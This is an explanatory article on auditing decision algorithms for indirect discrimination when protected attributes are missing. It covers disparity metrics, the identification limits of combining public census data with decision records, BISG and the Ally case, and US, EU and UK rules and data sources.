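# Auditing an algorithm with public data when its own data cannot be obtained

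## What the audit needs and what is missing

An algorithm audit checks an automated system that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a fraud inspector. In many audits, the auditor sorts those people by a protected attribute and checks whether some groups fared worse than others. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or the auditor uses to compare groups.

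A system can produce a disparity without using the protected attribute. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, scored more than 350,000 students for the risk that they were drawing a grant improperly. The scores depended on the student's type of education, age and distance from the parental address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that these seemingly neutral criteria contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and that nobody noticed for over ten years. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced EUR 61 million in compensation. American lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone differently because of their group.

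### Measuring a disparity

Three measures recur in the literature, and they can be defined precisely with the following notation. Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, such as an approved loan, and Ŷ = 0 means a refusal. A is the person's group, which is a for the group that usually does better and b for the one that usually does worse. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that gets the favourable decision.

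Demographic disparity is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

If a lender approves 72% of applicants in group a and 54% in group b, the demographic disparity is 18 percentage points. Some papers, including *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), subtract group a's rate from group b's, so readers need to check the sign before comparing figures across papers.

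The disparate impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

For the same lender, the ratio is 54/72, or 0.75. Ratios are more sensitive than differences when approvals are rare. For example, approval rates of 20% and 2% also differ by 18 points, but their ratio is 0.1.

The usual benchmark for the ratio comes from the 1978 US hiring guidelines. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.75 would fall below the threshold. The benchmark's official standing is now uncertain. The US Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, after the Justice Department found the guidelines unlawful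 in an opinion of June 9, 2026. The EEOC's proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio would remain a usable statistic even if the threshold were withdrawn.

True positive rate disparity narrows the comparison to people who in fact qualify. With Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan, it is

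P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

If the lender approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in group a and 80% of those in group b, the figure is 10 points.

The true positive rate disparity can give a very different result from the demographic disparity and the disparate impact ratio. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group a and 50 in group b would repay, and the lender approves exactly those 130 people. The demographic disparity is 30 points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.625, well under four-fifths. The true positive rate disparity is zero, because every creditworthy applicant got a loan. The gap has to be measured first, but whether the 30 points are objectionable depends on why the repayment rates differ and on the aims of the relevant law.

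Measuring true positive rate disparity also requires knowing which applicants would repay, and a lender learns this only for the people it approved.

### Why separate tables are not enough

Each of these measures rests on rates within a group, and a rate within a group is a fraction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) = P(Ŷ = 1 and A = b) / P(A = b)

An auditor can often get the denominator, the share of people in group b, from a census table. The numerator is the share of people who are in group b and got the favourable decision. To measure it directly, the auditor needs both the decision and the protected attribute for each person. For true positive rate disparity, the auditor also needs to know whether each of those people qualified.

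Some auditors do get such records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, used five years of real decisions to compare demographic groups across the recruitment process. But most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to Tomar (2025) in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. Sometimes the law forbids collecting it. US lenders, for example, may not collect race for most loans other than mortgages.

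In the Dutch case, DUO had the risk scores, but early investigators had no hard figures on students' migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that they worked from surnames and estimates instead. The national statistics office later supplied figures on migration background, but only in aggregate. These showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even where the assessed risk of fraud was low. The new figures revealed worse discrimination than the rough methods had, which is some reason to doubt that such methods always exaggerate.

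Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, formulated the problem in a way that suits most such audits. The auditor has primary data, which contain the system's decisions but not the protected attribute, and separate auxiliary data, usually public, which contain the protected attribute but not the decisions. The auditor links them through a proxy, a variable that appears in both datasets and carries information about the protected attribute.

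In the paper's example, a loan applicant named Jones lives in ZIP code 94122. The lender's file contains the surname, the ZIP code and the decision. The auxiliary data give the probability that someone with that surname in that ZIP code is white (47%), Asian or Pacific Islander (31%), or a member of another group. Neither dataset gives this applicant's race, and the auditor has only the surname and ZIP code to link the two. A shared identifier, such as a social security number, would let the auditor join the files person by person and count the decisions by race.

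### What auditors can get

Not every auditor gets the lender's file. Outsiders in particular depend on what the audited organisation will release. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), who simulate audits under restricted access in *Access Denied*, observe that organisations mostly grant data on their own terms. The table sets out four situations an auditor may meet.

| Situation | What the auditor has | What is missing | What public data could supply |
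|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions held but no protected attribute | Each person's decision, with details such as surname or district | Each person's group | Group shares by surname or district |
| A system that can be queried but no records of its users | The system's decision on any invented applicant | The real applicants and their groups | A realistic population to run through the system, with groups attached |
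| Published aggregate figures only | Totals, such as approvals per state | Every individual's decision and group | Group shares for the same states, and perhaps rates of qualification |
| No access to the system at all | No decisions | Decisions and groups | The make-up of the population that the system affects |

The lender and DUO have decisions but not the protected attribute. This is the most favourable of the four positions, because the decisions are real and concern real people.

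An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has what the literature calls black-box access. Such an auditor can learn how the system treats any combination of inputs but not how common each combination is in each group. Ramineni and colleagues use the example of a bank whose model decides on savings and occupation. The approval rate for an ethnic group is then a weighted average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | ethnicity) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | ethnicity)

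where the sum runs over every combination of savings and occupation. Queries answer for the left-hand factor in the sum. The right-hand factor is a fact about the population, and public tables tend to cover it only in part. A census table may cross occupation with ethnicity and leave savings out.

An auditor may have even less data to work with, only published totals. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) describes a hypothetical US health insurer that uses an undisclosed method to flag people as at risk of diabetes and publishes only the number flagged in each state. An auditor can combine those counts with public figures on each state's population and use the paper's methods to calculate a lower bound on the system's unfairness.

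Auditors who have no access to an algorithm or its decisions cannot measure a disparity from public data. The data describe the people affected but not the decisions made about them, so the demographic disparity could lie anywhere from minus 100 to plus 100 percentage points. US hiring guidelines still let enforcement agencies infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to keep records of its selection procedure's impact and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market. But that inference is partly a penalty for not keeping records. It doesn't estimate how the procedure treated applicants, since a group can be underrepresented because few of its members applied.

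### Why a bigger sample may not help

Two quite different things can leave an auditor unsure of a disparity, and people often confuse them.

Sampling error arises because the auditor sees only some of the people. Suppose an auditor of the lender that approves 72% of group a and 54% of group b does have decisions and groups for the same people, in a random sample of 100 from each group. The usual 95% margin of error on the 18-point gap is about plus or minus 13 points. A sample 100 times as large, with 10,000 from each group, cuts the margin to a tenth of that, about 1.3 points. This is why the hiring guidelines discount differences based on small numbers, and why Tomar's audits leave out any group with fewer than 25 labelled records.

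Lack of identification is a different matter. A quantity is identifiable if the available data would fix it uniquely, were the samples unlimited. If several values of the quantity fit the data equally well, it is not identifiable, and collecting more of the same data does nothing to separate them. Consider 100 applicants of whom the auditor knows only the totals:

| | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
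| Approved | ? | ? | 50 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The lender may have approved 30 people from group a and 20 from group b, in which case both groups have an approval rate of 50% and the demographic disparity is zero. It may instead have approved 40 from group a and 10 from group b, which makes the rates 67% and 25% and puts group b 42 points behind. Or it may have approved 20 from group a and 30 from group b, which puts group a 42 points behind. All three possibilities fit the totals exactly, and the same three sets of rates would still fit if every total were a thousand times larger, with 100,000 applicants.

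The table has four unknown cells, but the totals give only three independent constraints, as Kallus and colleagues point out. One cell is therefore free to vary. If the auditor can find the value of one cell, such as the number of people in group a who got loans, they can calculate the other three by subtraction.

A proxy helps by splitting the table into smaller ones, one for each district or surname. If everyone in a district belongs to group b, or if the lender approved everyone there, that district's table can be filled in only one way. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, demographic disparity is identifiable only when nearly every proxy value allows only one filling, which real surnames and districts seldom do. They conclude that any single figure computed from two such datasets is in some sense spurious, because it depends on an assumption that the data do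 not contain. "Spurious" is a strong word for estimates that regulators have relied on, but the proof supports the claim that they depend on such an assumption. An auditor who wants to avoid one can report sharp bounds, the narrowest range that contains every disparity consistent with the data. These bounds also have sampling error, because the auditor must estimate the totals from finite files.

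### A lender with two districts

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two districts. The primary data are the lender's records, which show each applicant's district and whether the lender approved the loan. The auxiliary data are a census table showing each group's share of the population in each district, so district is the proxy for group.

| | Applicants (lender) | Approved (lender) | Group a (census) | Group b (census) |
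|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 500 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| District 2 | 500 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Suppose too that the applicants in each district have the same mix of groups as the district's residents in the census. A real audit would need to check this assumption, because loan applicants are not a random sample of residents. Under this assumption, district 1 has 400 applicants from group b and 100 from group a, while district 2 has 100 from group b and 400 from group a. Each group therefore has 500 applicants in total. The lender approved 250 of the 500 applicants in district 1 and 400 of the 500 in district 2.

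The lender approves fewer people in the district where most of group b lives, but this doesn't show that it approves fewer people from group b. Statisticians call the problem of drawing conclusions about people from totals for places the ecological inference problem. The 250 approvals in district 1 could include all 100 of its applicants from group a, none of them, or any number in between. The lender doesn't know how many, and the census doesn't record loans.

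## What the rules require and what they forbid collecting

In the US, whether a lender may ask applicants their race depends on what the loan is for. The law requires most mortgage lenders to record it and bars most other lenders, including car lenders, from asking. Employers and insurers work under different rules, and European organisations under stricter ones, but many of them, like car lenders, can be liable for discrimination that doesn't show up in their own records.

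### Loans in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally stops lenders from even asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The reasoning is that a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race will find it harder to act on it. One of the exceptions lets a lender ask in order to test its own compliance.

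The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders above a certain size to ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. Lenders report the answers to the government along with the decision on each application, and the government publishes most of the data. This regime produces the best data, but if someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender has to fill in race and ethnicity from the applicant's appearance or surname, which are crude proxies.

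Small-business loans are due to move towards the mortgage model. A 2010 statute requires lenders to collect data on small-business applications, including the race, ethnicity and sex of the principal owners. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rewritten the rule that implements it, and lenders must comply from January 1, 2028. The rules for car loans, credit cards and personal loans stay the same. If the lender in the example makes car loans, an auditor has little data beyond the district table.

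### The Ally Bank case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, one of the largest car lenders in the country. Of that, $80 million was compensation for borrowers. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's credit, then let the dealer add a markup and keep part of the proceeds.

Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the agencies used BISG, which turns a surname and an address into probabilities of belonging to each racial group. They concluded that average markups were higher than those of white borrowers by 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers, and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. The agencies put the number of people who had overpaid at more than 235,000.

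Lenders objected to how the agencies had estimated race. Their trade association paid the consultancy Charles River Associates to test BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race is on file. When the consultants counted people as Black only if the probability was at least 80%, the method identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. This result has little bearing on the Ally case, because the agencies had used the probabilities directly, without a cut-off. More seriously, the consultants reported that using the probabilities directly also overstated disparities.

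Critics also argued that the comparison left out too many factors. Markups vary with the region, the length of the loan and whether the car is new. If these differ between groups, they could explain part of the gap.

Paying the compensation was also difficult. Probabilities can give a useful average over thousands of borrowers even when many individual guesses are wrong, but when compensation is paid to individuals, a wrong guess can send money to the wrong person. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee complained in a 2015 report that white borrowers would receive some of the money.

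Because Ally settled, no court ruled on the method. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB guidance that had warned car lenders they could be liable for dealers' markups.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The Ally case was about disparate impact, so the agencies didn't have to show that Ally meant to charge anyone more because of race. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to move away from this kind of liability wherever they could.

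The CFPB then removed the references to an "effects test" from Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, 2026. That wording dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The new text states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, a position the Bureau had never taken. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

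On this reading, the CFPB could not bring the Ally case today on the theory it used in 2013. Courts may read the Act differently, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, calls the courts' position unclear. Borrowers can still sue, and some states have their own lending laws. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

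The new rule doesn't lift the ban on asking about race, so car lenders that want to monitor their own decisions, and state regulators that want to check them, still lack that data. Federal examiners now have less reason to try to fill the gap.

### Insurance in Colorado

Colorado nearly wrote a proxy method into law. A 2021 statute prohibits unfair discrimination by insurers on grounds including race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). It targets insurers' use of external consumer data (information from outside the traditional insurance file) and of algorithms that draw on it.

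In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft regulation on how life insurers should test for discrimination. It specified Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a version of BISG that also uses first names. Insurers would have estimated race and ethnicity from each applicant's name and location, then compared outcomes (Troutman Pepper, client note, 2023). A statistically significant gap in approval rates of five percentage points or more would have led to further tests to find which variables were responsible.

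The Colorado Division of Insurance has never adopted that draft or any other testing standard. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) took effect on October 15, 2025 and extended life insurers' existing duties to private car and health insurers. Insurers must have policies and controls to determine whether their models may discriminate by race. They must also remedy any discrimination they detect through the Division's testing requirements, but the Division has not yet set those requirements.

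Insurers are supposed to describe their quantitative testing in their annual reports, but the Division has waived this requirement since 2024. It reissued the waiver on June 10, 2026, for all three kinds of insurance, until it adopts a standard, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the statute, insurers can choose BIFSG or another method, and they can file the report without showing that they tested at all.

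### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule, the 0.8 benchmark in the 1978 hiring guidelines, "merely a rule of thumb". The rule never bound a court, because the agency's power to issue binding rules under Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The EEOC acknowledges this limit in a statement on its 2026 plans.

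The four-fifths rule also ignores sample size. If an employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84, which passes, although a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the employer treated both groups alike. If it selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. The guidelines let agencies take account of both problems.

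The result also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. An employer that rejects 4% of one group and 8% of another has a selection ratio of 0.96, even though members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected.

A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that the employer broke the law. Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can then respond that a less harmful alternative was available and the employer refused to adopt it. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out a violation either, since smaller differences can count as disparate impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

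The federal government now opposes this framework. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their intent. The EEOC had already ordered its staff to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2025).

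The agency expected to issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. On that timetable, the guidelines are still formally in place this December.

The statute remains in force. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* described the Justice Department's opinion as a change in the federal position, not in the statute. Workers can still bring these claims to court themselves.

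The data may get worse, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have supplied the applicant data missing from a hiring audit. But they are one reason employers keep records of race and sex.

### New York's published bias audits

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when a law requires an audit but the demographic data are incomplete. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year and requires them to publish a summary of the results. For each race and sex category, the audit gives the share of applicants whom the tool selected or the share who scored above the median. It also gives the disparate impact ratio, which the law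 calls the impact ratio, by dividing each category's rate by the highest category's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio as low as 0.5 does not violate it.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Auditors may not fill these gaps with proxies, because the city's guidance does not allow inferred or imputed demographic data. They can only leave those applicants out and report how many there were.

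Taken at face value, at least one ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of audits, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together, and never by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues then calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could change each ratio. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both figures assume that all *x* applicants belong to the group. The low figure also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the high figure that it selected them all.

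For example, suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the top group's selection rate is 50%. The published impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants have no group on file, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and its impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. The audit would exactly meet the four-fifths rule, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about the group's actual impact ratio.

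Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The scenario is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants, whose group nobody recorded, can't all belong to every group at once, and the calculation holds the top group's rate fixed. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure dropped to 28%, which still leaves many results in doubt.

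The law doesn't require auditors to publish the selection rate among applicants with no group on file. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring it, a simple change that would narrow the range of possible impact ratios. In the example, if the tool selected 25 of the 50, the ratios could run from 0.64 to 1.04. That range is still wide, but it is about 40% narrower, and publishing the rate wouldn't require collecting any more demographic data.

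The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no enforcement action at the time of writing.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in EU or national law. The special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so a European auditor can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another.

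Inferring ethnicity may still be prohibited. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. It is therefore unclear whether an auditor may attach an estimated ethnicity to each named applicant. The auditor has a better argument that the prohibition does not apply if they group the decisions by district and compare them with a census table, without labelling any individual.

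The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has an exception for bias detection that originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, replaced this with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems and models that aren't high-risk. Using the exception is optional, and under the article's terms, nobody has to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

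The conditions are strict. The European Commission proposed allowing the processing where it was "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities advised in January that the standard should stay "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An organisation must secure the data, delete them after use and keep them from other parties, which complicates an audit by an outsider.

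The condition that matters most for audits with public data is that the organisation must be unable to detect the bias effectively with "other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". It must also record why such data weren't enough. In practice, an organisation that wants to collect ethnicity for an audit should first consider what it could learn from census tables, and be able to explain why that would not be enough. The methods in the following sections are therefore useful in Europe even to an organisation that ends up collecting ethnicity data.

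The duty to examine high-risk systems for bias has been postponed from August 2, 2026. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A European lender may already use Article 4a, but the Act does not require it to test its credit model for bias until December 2, 2027.

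The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, says in its guidance that a deliberate inference about someone's ethnicity is special category data even if the inference is uncertain. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it easier to use the real data, because it lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, provided they don't use it to make decisions about particular people.

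### What an estimated disparity is worth as evidence

A disparity figure can serve as a screening signal that justifies a closer look. It can also support a supervisory finding, in which a regulator concludes that a firm has broken the rules and asks for changes or money. It can also serve as proof in court, where the other side's expert will challenge every assumption behind it. The table shows the position in December 2026.

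| Regime | Is group membership on file? | Can an auditor infer it? | What a disparity figure can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Mostly | Yes, but there is seldom a need | A screening signal, since the public data omit credit scores; part of the proof in a housing case |
| US car, card and personal loans | No | Yes, as in the Ally case | No longer a CFPB finding of disparate impact; possible proof in private or state cases |
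| Colorado insurance | Usually not | Yes, but the state prescribes no method | A signal for the insurer's own controls |
| New York hiring tools | In part | No | A published statistic with no pass mark |
| US hiring under Title VII | In part | Depends on the court | A screening signal below four-fifths; proof only with further evidence |
| EU discrimination law | Seldom for ethnicity | Only within data protection law | Evidence that can shift the burden of proof |

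The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, in the last row, works differently from the American rules. A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove there was none. The directive's preamble lets national rules accept statistical evidence of discrimination. An estimate with an honestly stated margin of uncertainty might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation, which would then have a strong incentive to produce its own data.

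American courts have accepted BISG as evidence in at least one setting, voting rights. In a case against the East Ramapo school district in New York State, the plaintiffs' expert used it to estimate voters' race because the voter file didn't record it. The trial court relied on the estimates in 2020, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2021. Voting cases have long depended on estimates because the ballot is secret. A lender could argue that this reasoning doesn't extend to its own files, and that borrowers with the same surname and address may differ by race in ways that affect the price of a loan.

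## Choosing public data and checking that they fit

To choose auxiliary data, the auditor first checks which variables in the lender's file could also appear in a public dataset. A table of race by surname is useful only if the file contains names, and a table of race by neighbourhood only if it contains addresses. The auditor then checks how finely the public source describes group membership and whether it describes the right people.

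### The main sources

The US census tries to count everyone living in the country every ten years. Its tables give the number of people of each race and Hispanic origin down to the census block, which in a city is often a single city block. The latest count is for April 1, 2020.

The same census supplies the lists used to estimate the probabilities of a person's race from their name. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, each shared by at least 100 people. Until the Bureau released these lists in April 2026, the newest surname list came from the 2010 census. Names are much more informative about race for some groups than for others. According to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic. The ten most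 common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of that group, compared with 4.4% for the ten most common among white people.

The lists are national, which can mislead an auditor who works in one place. Most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black, as Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) note in *lBISG*, although Lee is also a common Asian surname. This is one reason BISG combines the surname with the place of residence. For people with rare surnames, which aren't on the lists, BISG can use only the place.

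Each year, the Census Bureau asks a sample of households about income, occupation, education and other topics for the American Community Survey (ACS). The survey's five-year tables go down to block groups, which are clusters of neighbouring blocks. Only a few dozen households in a block group may have answered, so sampling error can be large. Auditors can calculate this error from extra estimates that the Bureau publishes.

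The survey also comes as microdata, the anonymised answers of individual people. Each year's file covers about 1% of the population, according to the Census Bureau (2025). An auditor can use it to build tables that the Bureau doesn't publish, such as race by occupation by income. Their geography is coarse, though, because the smallest area they identify has at least 100,000 people. Microdata therefore suit an audit of a system that bases its decisions on occupation and income better than an audit where the neighbourhood is the only link.

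The Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* lists March 5, 2026, as the release date for the newest five-year microdata, which cover 2020 to 2024. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on December 4 that the next five-year tables are due in January 2027.

Ramineni and colleagues point auditors in Britain to the Office for National Statistics, which lets users build their own tables from 2021 census variables. An auditor can request ethnicity by occupation in a chosen area, for example, though the office withholds some combinations when counts would be too small. Britain has no official table of ethnicity by surname, so auditors there mostly have to link data by place, age and occupation.

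Unlike all of these, US mortgage disclosure records describe people who applied for credit. The public file gives each applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, the size of the loan, and the census tract of the property, an area of roughly 4,000 people. It has no names and leaves out most renters. For an audit of car loans, it isn't clear whether mortgage applicants represent the lender's customers better than ordinary residents do.

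Several southern states, including Florida and North Carolina, keep voter files that list every registered voter's name, address and self-reported race. *Comment* (2022), a paper on census privacy, notes that anyone can download North Carolina's. No other public source in this list has all three details for named individuals, so voter files are most valuable for testing a method, though researchers have also used them to add rarer surnames to the census list.

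| Source | What it can share with the lender's file | Finest area | Date | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census tables | Place, age, sex | Block | April 2020 | People the census missed |
| US census name lists | Surname or first name | Whole country | April 2020 | People with rare names |
| ACS five-year tables | Place, plus one or two other variables | Block group | 2020–2024 | Households outside the sample |
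| ACS microdata | Any combination of survey answers | Area of 100,000 people or more | 2020–2024 | Households outside the sample |
| UK census custom tables | Place, age, occupation and others | Small neighbourhood, for some tables | March 2021 | People the census missed |
| US mortgage records | Tract, income, loan size | Tract | Previous year | Anyone who didn't apply for a mortgage |
| State voter files | Name, address, age | Street address | Continuously updated | Non-citizens and unregistered adults |

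### What makes a source fit

The two datasets must code their shared variables the same way, which can be difficult. For example, a lender stores ZIP codes, which the postal service designs for delivering mail, while the census publishes tables for its own approximations of them. Occupation categories and age bands often differ too. Auditors usually merge categories until the two datasets match, but coarser categories carry less information about group membership.

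The categories of the protected attribute can also be too broad. The census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese descent into one "Asian" group. BISG assumes that within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) show how a broad category breaks this assumption. An Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

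The public data must also describe the right population. Kallus and colleagues start from a demanding version of this condition, in which both datasets are random samples from the same population. Hardly any lender could meet it. In a footnote, however, the paper replaces it with a weaker condition that is enough for its main results:

P_aux(A = b | Z = z) = P(A = b | Z = z) for every proxy value z

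Here Z is the proxy, P_aux refers to the people in the auxiliary data, and P refers to the people the system decides on. The equation requires group b to make up the same share of both populations at each value of the proxy, but a value can be more common in one population than in the other.

The lender's two districts can therefore be of very different sizes. Suppose the census counts 9,000 residents in district 1 and 1,000 in district 2, while the lender has 500 applicants from each. The condition holds as long as group b makes up 80% of both residents and applicants in district 1, and 20% of both in district 2. The auditor should take the group shares from the census but the number of people in each district from the lender. The proxy-weighted disparity, which counts each applicant towards both groups in proportion to the district's shares, is then 18 points. If the auditor also took the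 district sizes from the census, it would be 8.4 points.

### When applicants differ from residents

Even the weaker condition fails if the groups apply at different rates within a district. Suppose district 1 has 4,000 adult residents in group b and 1,000 in group a. If 300 people from group b and 200 from group a apply for a loan, group b makes up 80% of the adult residents but only 60% of the applicants. This could happen because the lender advertises mainly to better-off households, or because people in group b expect a refusal and don't apply.

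If nothing changes in district 2, the lender now has 600 applicants from group a and 400 from group b. The approval rates in the two districts are still 50% and 80%, so the proxy-weighted estimates are:

Group a: (200 × 50% + 400 × 80%) / 600 = 70%

Group b: (300 × 50% + 100 × 80%) / 400 = 57.5%

The disparity is 12.5 points, whereas the census shares give 18. The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.82, which puts the lender above the four-fifths threshold. The census in this example is accurate and the lender's records are complete, so more data of either kind would not reveal the mistake.

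The same method gives a figure of 12.5 with the right group shares. This may not be the true disparity, because the method still assumes that the lender treats both groups alike within each district.

### Errors in the census

The census itself misses some groups more than others. The Census Bureau (2022) checked its 2020 count against a separate survey and found these net errors:

| Group | Net error in the 2020 count |
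|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Non-Hispanic white people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |

The census undercount of Hispanic people was 1.54% in 2010 and has since more than tripled. Some of the census's race data are also estimates. For 3.4% of people in housing units, the Bureau had no usable individual answers and filled in their characteristics, including race, statistically.

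These errors matter much less to the lender's audit than who applies. Suppose group b is Hispanic, group a is non-Hispanic white, and the national error rates hold in both districts. Correcting the counts raises group b's share from 80% to 81.1% in district 1 and from 20% to 21.1% in district 2. The estimated disparity is still 18.0 points, because the two changes almost cancel out. A local undercount could distort the estimate more if it affected only one district.

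The Bureau also deliberately added small random amounts to most published 2020 counts to protect people's privacy, a technique known as differential privacy. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, estimated that the resulting errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, except in places with few people.

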